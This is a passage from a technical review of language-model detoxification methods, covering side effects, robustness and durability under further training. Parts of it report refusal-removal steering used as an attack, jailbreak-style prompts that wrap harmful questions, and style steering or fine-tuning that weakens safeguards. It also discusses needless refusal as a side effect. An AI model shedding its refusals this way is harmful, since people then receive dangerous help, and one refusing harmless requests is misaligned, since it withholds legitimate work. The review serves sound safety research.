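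The choice of toxicity classifier affects the size of the improvement more than the overall ranking of methods. Rodríguez and colleagues also classified the continuations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By this measure, Linear-AcT reduced Gemma's toxicity from 13.42% to 4.14%, or about threefold, compared with more than sevenfold under the RoBERTa classifier. On Llama-3-8B, the change of classifier reversed the order of the two leading steering methods, putting ITI slightly ahead of Linear-AcT (6.53% against 6.68%). Both methods outperformed AurA in this study under either classifier.

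CANS and SFT also worked better on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B than on the base model Llama-2-7B. CANS removed 95% of toxic prompts on Qwen3-4B and 56% on Llama-2-7B, while SFT removed 77% and 52%. AurA removed a little over 40% on both. One possible explanation is that instruction tuning has already taught Qwen3-4B a polite way to continue, which SFT and CANS can strengthen. But the two models also differ in size, age and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

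Ability test results also mean different things for base models and chatbots. Llama-2-7B was never trained to follow instructions, so Wu and colleagues gave it two worked examples before each IFEval question. Such a model has less instruction-following ability to lose. Results on Llama-2-7B, or on the models in the perplexity-limited tests, may therefore understate how much detoxification would harm a chatbot.

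### Comparing methods at equal toxicity

Most of these problems come from representing a method by a single strength setting. Each strength produces one level of toxicity and some loss of fluency and general ability, and plotting the results for all strengths gives a curve. A fair comparison measures how much fluency and ability the model loses under each method at the same level of toxicity.

In an invented example, a model produces toxic text for 20% of prompts. Lowering this to 10% reduces capability by 0.5 points with method A and 1.5 points with method B. Lowering it to 4% reduces capability by 6 points with A and 2.5 points with B. A will look better in a study that allows a loss of at most one point, but B will look better in one that reports the strongest settings. Both results are correct, and the right choice depends on how much toxicity the user can accept.

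Wu and colleagues published results for five settings of uniform scaling, enough for a rough comparison at equal toxicity. The last column below shows the model's estimated capability under uniform scaling at the other method's toxic rate, using a straight line between the two nearest settings. AurA uses its original Jigsaw examples here.

| Model and toxic rate | Other method's capability | Uniform scaling's capability |
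|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 21.7% | AurA: 37.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, 17.8% | SFT: 34.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 10.8% | AurA: 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4.5% | SFT: 73.9 | 72.8 |

The methods are now much closer in how much they harm performance. In the main table, uniform scaling seemed to harm Qwen3-4B slightly more than AurA did, but at AurA's toxic rate it does slightly less harm. SFT does worse than uniform scaling on Llama-2-7B and better on Qwen3-4B. Each score has a sampling error of about a point, so none of these four differences is strong evidence that one method is generally less harmful to performance.

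CANS's lead doesn't depend on this adjustment. On both models, it has a lower toxic rate than AurA, SFT and uniform scaling, and its capability is at least as high. Weakening those methods to recover capability would increase their toxicity. Wu and colleagues didn't test Linear-AcT, PID steering, conditional steering or a fully DPO-trained model, so the lead could be smaller against stronger methods.

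Methods need to be compared at equal toxicity rather than equal strength settings, because a strength of 1 means something different for each method. It may mean suppressing a neuron completely or, for a steering vector, adding the average difference once. In a study of another behaviour, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) report that neuron edits preserved output quality at strengths where residual-stream steering degraded it. This offers some support for neuron edits, subject to the same caution about comparing strengths.

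Researchers can also compare the toxicity of methods that do similar harm to fluency or general ability. Yang and colleagues' test of DPO and probe steering on Llama-3.1-8B comes close, since the two methods had similar perplexity, but their F1 scores differed. Methods that match on one measure can differ on another, so a full comparison needs a separate curve for perplexity on ordinary text, the quality of the model's own writing and each ability test.

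The curves compare methods fairly only if researchers tune every method with similar effort, on prompts kept out of the final test, and check that each baseline reproduces its published results. Comparisons at low toxicity also need larger samples. A rate of 0.5% on 1,000 prompts is only five toxic continuations, so a few borderline decisions by the classifier can change which method ranks first.

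## Which other behaviours change

A model can keep its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and still become wordier, flatter its users more or lean further to one political side. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from two large studies of activation steering. Neither steered a model away from toxic text or measured how toxic its output was, so they are only indirect evidence about detoxification, but they show how wide-ranging the side effects of steering can be.

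### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on 67 behaviours, such as giving examples, showing empathy, asking clarifying questions and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it to every token at one middle layer. On each Gemma model, 52 of the vectors reliably changed their own behaviour in the intended direction, and 47 did on Qwen. Ong and colleagues measured the side effects of these vectors in four steps:

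1. Find the widest range of strengths, from steering against the behaviour to steering towards it, at which the text does not degenerate. Its perplexity may rise by at most 20%.
2. At five strengths within this range, generate four responses to each of 96 prompts. The prompts include ambiguous requests, coding problems, angry customers and requests that sound dangerous.
3. Have another language model, Gemma-4-31B, score every response on all 67 behaviours, in most cases from 1 to 4.
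4. For each behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores and calculate how much the score changes over the whole range of strengths.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour typically changed about 22 others on Gemma-3-4B, 32 on Gemma-3-12B and 33 on Qwen. The number also varied between behaviours. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed 9.

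The median significant change over the steering range was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The range covers steering in both directions, so the typical change from the unsteered model was about half as large. Some effects were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly changed its initiative score by 1.09 points over the range.

Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects come from what the vectors represent and not just from disturbing the model. However, this control covered only six cases with one random seed.

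Steering tended to make the model either more elaborate, with more examples, explanations and suggestions, or more terse. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Response length alone explained at most 19%, so the content of the responses changed too. However, 43% to 50% of the individual side effects came mostly from something other than this pattern.

The scores appear consistent but may not match human judgement. A second judge model, from a different family, ranked the responses it rescored in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.93). One author also corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours. The corrected ratings met the preset standard for agreement with the judge on only four behaviours, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent.

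A toxicity vector applied to every token would probably also have side effects, but it is hard to guess how many from a range as wide as 9 to 36. Conditional steering might cause fewer, but Ong and colleagues did not test it.

### Predicting side effects from similarity

Ong and colleagues found that a common safety check for steering vectors is unreliable. The check measures the cosine similarity between a new vector and the direction for a behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing harmful requests. Low similarity is supposed to mean that the vector leaves that behaviour alone. However, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its effect on refusals, so a toxicity vector with low similarity to that direction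 could still change refusals.

One reason is that side effects, unlike similarity, can depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, one effect was likewise an increase and the other a decrease.

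Ong and colleagues therefore predict the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ with a formula that treats the two differently:

$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j .$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$. The matrix $W$ estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear four or five layers later. The vector $r_j$ comes from a linear probe that predicts the judge's score for behaviour $j$. Ong and colleagues fit $W$ and the probes on ordinary text from the unsteered model, so they can make the prediction before steering.

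An invented two-dimensional example shows how the signs can differ. Let $W$ leave vectors unchanged. Thoroughness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and uncertainty has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (1, 1). Each vector raises its own probe's score by 1. Steering towards thoroughness also raises the uncertainty score by 1, but steering towards uncertainty lowers the thoroughness score by 1. The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, which would wrongly suggest that neither behaviour affects the other.

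In practice, the formula is only a modest improvement. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of its own strongest predictions, and the difference was within the margin of error on every model, although Ong and colleagues describe the formula's result as a substantial gain over simple baselines. The formula's top 10% also included only 18% to 23% of the largest side effects that actually occurred. Developers can use it to choose which behaviours to test first, but they would still have to test the steered model.

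### Steering against bias, hallucination and refusal

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered the models to show less bias, to hallucinate less (make fewer unsupported or contradictory claims) and to stop refusing harmful requests. The last is a deliberate attack, included to test how robust the models' safety training is. They measured side effects on behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing uncritically with the user), moral judgement, political views and reasoning, using 18 datasets in total.

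One of the two bias tests comes closer to measuring toxicity than any other test in either study. In it, the model says whether it agrees with statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic statements about demographic groups. Steering on this test teaches the model to reject toxic statements, but a model that rejects all of them could still write toxic text of its own, such as an insult to a user.

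Siu and colleagues summarise side effects in a measure they call entanglement:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$ and the sum covers the $n$ datasets that the steering did not target. If three scores change by 1, −5 and 10 points, entanglement is 6.5 points. Improvements count as much as losses, so high entanglement means that the model changed a lot, not necessarily that it got worse.

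Reasoning was barely affected, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, moral judgement and political judgement changed much more, with entanglement above 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. Ability tests, the usual check on detoxified models, can therefore miss the behaviours that change most.

It was also hard to predict one model's side effects from another's. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political views to the left and Llama's to the right. Across all the tests, the political shifts ranged from 25% rightward to 28% leftward. Removing refusals made the models more sycophantic. It also made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements, but had almost no such effect on Qwen. Refusing harmful requests and rejecting toxic statements therefore seem closely linked in some models and largely separate in others.

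Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, yet it changed the hallucination rates of Gemma and Qwen. The best method depended on the model. LAT, which adds directions at several layers, had the best ratio of intended effect to entanglement on Gemma and Qwen but the worst on Llama.

Siu and colleagues limited responses to 64 tokens and had the models answer without reasoning first. The results may differ in longer conversations, where an early change in tone could affect everything that follows.

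### Where conditional steering helps and fails

Siu and colleagues compared the side effects of three versions of steering. In the standard version, they rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. In the third version, they replaced the filter with the gate from CAST, which steers only on prompts similar to the target.

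For refusal, gated steering was as effective as the unfiltered version, and its entanglement was close to that of the standard version. Gated steering was also usually the most effective option against hallucination and added only minor side effects.

The gate worked poorly for bias. According to Siu and colleagues, it opened when it should have stayed closed because the bias prompts were too similar to the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it. Conditional steering that reduced Qwen's stereotyped answers could also make it agree with more toxic statements. Detoxification could have the same gating problem with harmless text that resembles abuse, such as a complaint that quotes an insult.

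The gate sometimes failed to prevent side effects even when the steering targeted hallucination. After conditional steering against claims that contradict the given text, Llama answered some harmful requests, was far more biased and did worse at moral judgement. A closed gate leaves the model unchanged, so these side effects must come from prompts on which the gate opened. This gate decides once for the whole prompt. A gate that decides at each token, as in DSAS, might do better, but Siu and colleagues did not test one.

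### Neuron suppression and text that contains abuse

Researchers have tested the neuron-suppression methods AurA and CANS on far fewer behaviours than Ong and colleagues or Siu and colleagues tested for steering. Apart from the behaviours these methods were meant to change, the tests covered only fluency and general ability, so they would not show whether a model had become more sycophantic or changed its political views. Neuron suppression has fewer known side effects than steering partly because fewer people have looked for them. There is reason to expect more, because polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated concepts and suppressing them can affect more than the target behaviour.

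The clearest known side effect is that the model gets worse at predicting toxic text. Suau and colleagues measured perplexity on six categories of toxic comments, including insults, threats and identity hate, before and after applying AurA. They report a median increase of 193, but this is the difference between the median before (about 164) and the median after (about 357). The median of the individual increases in their table is about 173.

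For ordinary text, the paper gives an increase of 0.59 in one place and 1.39 in another. The second figure is again a difference between medians (6.24 and 7.63), although the caption calls it a mean. The average of the seven models' increases on Wikipedia is only 0.44. The change in perplexity also varies a lot between models:

| Model | Wikipedia, before → after | Insults, before → after |
|---|---|---|
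| GPT2-XL | 29.1 → 28.1 | 204.6 → 286.3 |
| MPT-7B | 6.0 → 6.3 | 222.4 → 497.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2 → 7.0 | 182.3 → 357.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.0 → 8.0 | 87.2 → 4,874.7 |

When perplexity doubles, the geometric mean of the token probabilities halves, so a 20-token insult becomes about a million times less likely. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity on the six categories rose 18-fold to 68-fold.

Suau and colleagues conclude that AurA makes models worse at predicting toxic text but not non-toxic text. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the toxic texts are informal comments and the non-toxic ones are encyclopedia articles. AurA may also have made the models worse at predicting harmless comments. Measuring perplexity on non-toxic comments from the same collection would show how much of the increase in perplexity is due to toxicity. AurA's example sentences also came from this collection,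 so the effect could be smaller on toxic text from other sources.

They also suggest that the effect explains why human raters found AurA's continuations less coherent. But judging from their averages, AurA's version was less coherent in about 34% of the comparisons where it was less toxic than the original, and in about 55% of those where it was more toxic. The loss of coherence therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from avoiding toxic words.

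#### Recognising, quoting and discussing abuse

Some uses require a model to handle toxic language without being toxic. A moderator may ask it to classify a comment, a lawyer to quote a threat word for word, and a teacher to explain why a term is offensive. The perplexity results suggest different risks for each:

- Quoting is the most exposed, because the model has to produce the very words that AurA makes less likely. A quotation in the prompt could still help, since the model can copy from it, but AurA scales the neurons in the same way whether the model is insulting someone or quoting an insult.
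- Recognition could suffer because AurA most strongly dampens the neurons that best separate toxic from non-toxic text. Other neurons may carry the same information, however, and a model can recognise a word that it would rarely write.
- Discussion depends on both, but the model can often describe a slur without repeating it.

Suau and colleagues did not test any of these uses. The closest evidence comes from Goyal and colleagues, whose steered Gemma model could still discuss swear words but censored or altered some of them. This fits the idea that a model gets worse at quoting offensive language before it gets worse at understanding it.

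Researchers could test this directly by giving the original and detoxified models the same abusive messages and asking them to classify, quote, translate and summarise each one. Classification accuracy would measure recognition, and the share of exact copies would measure quoting. They could test all three approaches this way, at settings that reduce toxic output equally.

### Longer answers and milder opinions

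AurA also made some answers to harmless questions wordier, which explains part of the drop in TriviaQA scores. Suau and colleagues attribute at least half of the drop to this wordiness, but their check on Falcon-7B, the only model for which they report one, implies about 42%.

The most common side effect in the steering experiments was a shift between elaborate and terse answers. Neuron suppression can also make answers terser, as happened when Wang and colleagues applied text-only factors to an image model. Developers should therefore measure answer length directly, since it is easy to check and can distort other test results.

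A few sample outputs suggest that AurA may also suppress mild criticism. Suau and colleagues told Falcon-7B-instruct not to say anything nice and had it complete the sentence "Giraffes are". The original model called giraffes stupid and ugly, but also "overrated" and "odd-looking". With AurA, both the insults and the milder criticism disappeared, and the model mostly gave neutral facts, for example that giraffes are large hoofed mammals, even though the instruction called for criticism. Eight examples per model are far too few to establish that this happens more generally. If it does, a detoxified model may be less useful for writing a negative review or pointing out faults in an essay.

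### Dialects and identity terms

The best-known side effects of detoxification affect minority groups. Two 2021 papers, by Xu et al. and Welbl et al., found that detoxified language models became worse at handling minority dialects and texts about minority groups. The methods they tested included training on filtered text. Toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of minority dialects and of texts that mention minorities, so filtering with them removes too much of this text and leaves the model fewer examples to learn from.

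These findings come from older models and methods, but their cause could also affect all three current approaches. Each approach learns what to change from examples labelled as toxic, so if an identity term is more common in those examples than in the others, the intervention can treat the term itself as a sign of toxicity.

The size of the effect depends on the method. In a hypothetical example, one neuron responds only to the word "gay", which occurs in 8% of the toxic sentences and 2% of the non-toxic ones. Its AUROC is 0.53, so AurA would scale its output to 94% of the original value. Another neuron responds to a common feature of a dialect, found in 30% of the toxic sentences and 10% of the non-toxic ones. Its AUROC is 0.60, so AurA would scale its output to 80%. AurA would therefore affect the dialect more than the single word.

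A difference-of-means vector would also contain both features, so unconditional steering would push the model away from them even in harmless text. The effect of DPO depends on the preference pairs. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, any harmless feature that their classifier mistakes for toxicity could become more common in the rejected answers. Their Wikipedia prompts contain little dialect, so the pairs would do little to correct the mistake.

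Existing results don't show how large these effects are. Suau and colleagues found that AurA raised Falcon-40B's perplexity on hateful comments about identity groups from 171 to 405, but they did not report a figure for harmless comments about the same groups. Siu and colleagues tested stereotypes and agreement with toxic statements, but not how well the models handle a dialect. A useful test would compare perplexity before and after detoxification on harmless texts that differ in dialect or in the group they mention. A larger increase for one group would show unequal treatment, which can't be seen from average perplexity on Wikipedia.

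### Refusals

These interventions can make a model refuse requests more or less often as a side effect. Ong and colleagues cite several studies in which steering towards harmless compliance or a particular style made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In their own experiments on Qwen, the shift between elaborate and terse answers accounted for much of the effect on safety behaviours, including refusal. An intervention that seems to change only a model's style could therefore weaken its safeguards.

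The opposite problem is needless refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. Siu and colleagues did not steer models towards refusing, because earlier work had found that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse everything. Detoxification could accidentally add some of this direction if many of the non-toxic examples are refusals. Similarly, if the preferred answer to an abusive prompt in DPO is usually a refusal, the model may learn to refuse any prompt containing offensive words, even if the user only wants to report or understand them.

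Siu and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on human preferences made models more sycophantic, more politically biased or less truthful. These models learned from general preferences, not from pairs of toxic and non-toxic answers, so detoxification may not have the same effects.

The usual tests of detoxification would not reveal needless refusals. On RealToxicityPrompts, a model that declined every prompt would get a nearly perfect score, because a polite refusal contains nothing toxic. Its perplexity on Wikipedia might not rise either. Ong and colleagues' prompts include harmless requests that sound dangerous, many of them adapted from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. Giving a model these requests before and after detoxification would show whether its lower toxicity comes partly from declining to answer.

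## Whether the effect holds under new prompts, models and further training

Developers usually tune and test a detoxification method on one model with one kind of prompt. Later, users may tell the model to be abusive, write to it in other languages or train it further. Toxic output can then return. Toxicity can also stay low while the method causes worse side effects, which a toxicity score alone would not reveal.

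### Instructions to be toxic

Suau and colleagues tested AurA against hostile instructions on Falcon-7B-instruct, a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions. They put a pre-prompt, an instruction asking for either harmless or toxic text, before the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

The toxic pre-prompts raised the unmodified model's toxicity by a factor of 1.58 on average. With these pre-prompts, AurA roughly halved toxicity, and in the best case it cut toxicity by a factor of 2.51. Under most of them, the model with AurA was less toxic than the unmodified model with no pre-prompt, and the average reduction from that level was a factor of 1.24.

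AurA also helped when the pre-prompt asked for harmless text. That instruction alone reduced toxicity only 1.28-fold, but adding AurA brought the reduction to 2.35-fold, so AurA contributed a factor of about 1.8. Its effect is therefore similar under both kinds of instruction, but the instructions still change toxicity almost as much as they do without AurA. With AurA, toxicity is about 81% of the original level under toxic pre-prompts and 43% under pre-prompts asking for harmless text, a 1.9-fold difference, compared with about twofold without AurA.

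AurA didn't work against some toxic pre-prompts. Suau and colleagues found that these mostly asked the model to be unethical and foolish, which the Jigsaw comments used to set AurA's factors don't necessarily cover. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose only from 12.2 to 13.1, so there was little sign of wider damage. A broader set of examples might make AurA work on these prompts too, but its collapse on harmful requests suggests that using such a set could also damage the model.

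DPO and DSAS, the steering method with a gate for each token, both reduced toxicity on prompts unlike their training examples. This was a milder test, because nobody told the model to be toxic. The results don't show how well either method would work when a user openly asks for abusive text.

AurA scales activations down, so it should remove more when an instruction makes toxic neurons more active, whereas a fixed steering vector subtracts the same amount. Suppose an instruction raises a token's toxic coordinate from 6 to 9. Before the instruction, either halving the coordinate or subtracting 3 would have lowered it enough, to 3. Afterwards, halving gives 4.5 but subtracting 3 gives 6. A fixed vector may therefore need a higher strength against hostile instructions, which would increase its side effects on harmless text.

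### Harmful questions and pseudo-detoxification

A model can also appear to withstand hostile prompts because it no longer writes meaningful text. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, which tested small weight edits that train a model to answer a particular harmful prompt safely. Each prompt combined a harmful question with text meant to get the model to answer it. The tests measured unsafe answers, not toxic language, but the same problem can affect a toxicity score.

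The main method Dong and colleagues tested, DINM, compares a model's internal representations of safe and unsafe inputs to find where to edit, then updates the weights there. At a strong setting, it eliminated most unsafe answers on 50 test items, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then produced almost nothing but repeated words, such as "Car" over and over. An automatic classifier rates such output as safe, so they call this pseudo-detoxification. Of the six models they tested, only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

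Weaker edits didn't solve the problem on Mistral-7B. More editing steps reduced unsafe answers but increased repetition, and the improvement levelled off before the edit was very effective. Dong and colleagues therefore count both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. This count still misses some damage, because their detector finds only extreme repetition.

They then edited each model on ten unsafe examples, one after another, and tested it on all ten after each edit. The number of failures fell steadily only for Llama-2-7B. The other models failed in different ways:

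- Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became much more repetitive, so the side effects grew.
- Ministral-8B stayed fluent but gave more unsafe answers, apparently because the edits interfered with one another.
- Qwen2-7B improved at first and got worse after more than eight edits.

Ten examples in a single random order are too few to rank the models, but they show that edits that work individually can fail when combined. DPO may avoid part of this problem because it trains on thousands of pairs together, so a later example is less likely to undo what the model learned from an earlier one.

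### Other languages

Dong and colleagues also translated 100 test items into eight languages. Edits made in English protected most models much less in the other languages. The main exception was again Qwen2-7B edited with DINM. Even when the researchers edited and tested a model in the same language, only this combination worked consistently. The other models did worse in languages with less training data, such as Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made a model less safe.

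These results contrast with the earlier finding that DPO on English pairs alone reduced toxicity in other languages. The two studies used different training methods, and one measured answers to harmful questions while the other measured toxic text. DPO may have transferred better because training on many varied pairs teaches the model something more general than training on a single exchange.

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce toxicity across languages, but its side effects depend on the model. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) covers seven languages, including Amharic, Arabic and Hindi. Detoxification harmed the general knowledge of Aya-23-8B. On mT5-large, it lowered toxicity in all the languages and left general knowledge intact, but perplexity got worse. The best training language was Spanish for BLOOM-7B1, while English and German worked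 better for other models.

### Gated and ungated models

A method that works well on one model may do almost nothing on another. When Suau and colleagues set the best-chosen expert neurons to zero, toxicity fell 3.7-fold on Mistral-7B and 2.9-fold on Llama-2-7B, but at most 1.1-fold on the GPT-2, Falcon and MPT models. AurA's reductions varied less from model to model.

Suau and colleagues point to the feed-forward layer as an important difference between Mistral and the other models. Mistral and Llama-2 use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each activation is the product of two quantities:

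$$m_i=s(g_i\cdot x)\,(k_i\cdot x),\qquad s(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $g_i$ is a second set of fixed weights, and $s$ is the non-linearity. Setting either quantity to zero makes the neuron's output zero, even if only one of them responds to toxicity. This alone can't explain why zeroing works much better on gated models, because an ungated neuron's output is also zero when its input is set to zero. Toxicity may be easier to isolate in gated layers, but the experiments didn't test this.

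Mistral and Llama-2 also differ from the other models in their training data, so the gate may not be the cause. The Mistral result is more convincing than the Llama-2 result because zeroing raised perplexity much less on Mistral.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that AurA also worked on two newer gated models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Running the zeroing method on these two models would help show whether its success on Mistral comes from the gate. Training two models that differ only in the gate would be more conclusive, but much more expensive.

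### Steering strength and layer

The effect of steering also depends on which part of the layer it acts on. Rodríguez and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for the attention part, the feed-forward part and, on Gemma, the normalisation steps that rescale their outputs. They required every setting to keep the rise in Wikipedia perplexity below one point. The table gives the best strength for each part and the share of toxic continuations at that strength.

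| Model and location | ITI | ActAdd | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, attention | 8: 0.74% | 0.5: 4.17% | 1: 0.90% |
| Gemma-2-2B, normalisation | 13: 3.08% | 0.1: 4.08% | 1: 0.56% |
| Gemma-2-2B, feed-forward | 1: 4.50% | 0.5: 3.96% | 1: 1.30% |
| Llama-3-8B, attention | 3: 1.60% | 0.3: 5.57% | 1: 1.35% |
| Llama-3-8B, feed-forward | 1: 5.62% | – | 0.8: 2.23% |

The unmodified models produced toxic continuations 4.17% and 5.80% of the time. ITI worked well on attention in both models, but at very different strengths. On the feed-forward part, ITI gave no useful reduction at any strength within the perplexity limit, and it made Gemma slightly more toxic. ActAdd had little effect in any of these settings.

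Linear-AcT needed much less tuning. Its best strength was 1 in four of the five cases, and it reduced toxicity in all of them. But it did more harm in some parts of the model than in others. Applying it to Llama's feed-forward part lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 0.8 points for attention, and left more toxicity. Its best location on Gemma, the normalisation steps, doesn't exist in Llama-3-8B, so developers couldn't copy that setup to Llama.

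Small choices in how to compute the intervention matter too. Linear-AcT reduced Gemma's toxicity to 0.70% when Rodríguez and colleagues summarised each example by the average over all its tokens, and to 0.47% when they used only the last token. But MMLU accuracy was 51.9% with the average and 48.5% with the last token, so a developer who looked only at toxicity would pick the less accurate version.

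Setting the strength too high can be far worse. Rodríguez and colleagues tried ITI strengths from 1 to 15 while steering towards truthful answers. In both models, the worst settings at some locations more than halved MMLU accuracy. They ran each setting only once in this test, but a loss this large is unlikely to be noise.

*CausalDetox* (2026), which steers selected attention heads, reports that a strength of 5, with either 18 or 36 heads, gave the best balance between toxicity and fluency on every model tested. Doubling the strength on Llama-3-8B raised perplexity from 13.25 to 14.53. Some steering methods may therefore have a default strength that suits several models, at least on one benchmark.

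Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that a steering strength calibrated in single-turn chat does not carry over to agents, and that the direction of the mismatch differs between models.

With fine-tuning, developers can reuse the training text on another model without copying internal settings. *UniDetox* (2025) describes fine-tuning OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B on the same detoxifying text, derived from GPT-2 XL, with the same training settings. This reduced toxicity more than the competing methods did on all three models. Three of those methods, including DExperts, needed separate tuning and a separate toxic component or version for each model, and their results still varied more. A safety instruction in the prompt reduced toxicity slightly on OPT-6.7B but did not detoxify the other two models.

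The texts in most of these tests are short, so a good score doesn't show that the effect lasts through a long conversation.

### Further fine-tuning

Developers often train a released model further, and this can bring toxicity back even if the new data are harmless. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) took six models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions and avoid toxic output. They briefly trained each one on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke toxic text. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs. Microsoft had not released untuned versions of the Phi models.

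| Model | Before the developer's tuning | After the developer's tuning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Further training raised toxicity in five of the six models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, it undid almost 90% of the reduction from the developers' tuning. Llama-2-7B showed no credible change, but it already had the highest toxicity rate of the six after its developers' tuning.

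This fits the view of Yang and colleagues that training only thinly masks toxicity, but other explanations are possible. The tuned models may have learned to reply to an abusive sentence opening, and the further training may have made them more likely to continue it instead. Gemma-2B also ended up well above its original 5.0%, so losing its earlier tuning can't fully explain the rise. Training the untuned models on the same data would help separate these effects. The developers' tuning involved much more than detoxification, so the results don't show how durable DPO is by itself.

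Further training doesn't always raise toxicity. Hawkins and colleagues also tested two popular versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had adapted for Chinese and German. Neither differed credibly in toxicity from the original tuned model.

#### Edits written into the weights

Further training may also undo neuron suppression once developers have folded its factors into the weights, because it can change those weights. The closest evidence concerns edits to facts rather than toxicity. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared edited models before and after fine-tuning in 254 configurations and found that the edits generally decayed.

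The size of the loss varied greatly. On Llama-2-7B, 1,000 edits made with a method called AlphaEdit had a success rate of 93%, which fell to 50% after a lightweight form of fine-tuning and to 24% after training all the weights. On GPT-J, the same number of AlphaEdit edits were almost unaffected by training all the weights, with a success rate of 99% before and after. In a few cases the success rate rose slightly.

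AlphaEdit limits side effects by confining each edit to directions that hardly affect the model's existing knowledge, but this may make the edits less durable. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite these directions freely because doing so doesn't increase the training loss. After lightweight fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits fell by 35 points, compared with 10 points for MEMIT, an older method.

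CANS might have a similar weakness, since it makes its largest changes to neurons that matter little for ordinary text. But ordinary training might barely change those neurons, for the same reason. Fine-tuning a model after CANS and then measuring toxicity again would show whether the reduction lasts.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also reports that models retain edited facts less well than facts from their original training. It suggests that a model learns ordinary facts from many phrasings and stores them across several layers, whereas an edit often relies on one phrasing and a few layers. If so, AurA's effect could last longer than a typical factual edit because AurA changes neurons throughout the network. But widespread changes don't always last, since the developers' tuning that Hawkins and colleagues studied was not a small local edit either.

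#### Steering vectors computed before the training

Later training can change the representations that a stored steering vector acts on. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) gives some indirect evidence of how well vectors transfer between versions of a model, using vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. Three base models gained 28% to 38% as much from their instruction-tuned versions' vectors as from their own. For the two base models that had versions trained for mathematics, vectors from those versions gave 32% and 74% of the gain.

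These figures suggest that much of the benefit is lost, although the paper concludes that the useful directions largely survive fine-tuning. The figures also come from applying a tuned model's vectors to its base model, whereas a detoxified model would need its old vector to work after further training.

A steering vector can become outdated if further training changes the model's toxicity direction. Suppose steering used to subtract 3 units along that direction, and training has since rotated it by 60 degrees. The old vector now removes only 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 units of toxicity and also moves the representation 3 × sin 60° ≈ 2.6 units in an unrelated direction. Doubling the strength removes the full 3 units again, but increases the unrelated shift to 5.2 units. The toxicity score could then look as good as it did before the training, even though the side effects had increased.

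Developers can compute a new steering vector after each round of training instead of relying on an outdated one. They would also have to choose the steering strength again and repeat the tests for side effects, because the old results came from a different model.
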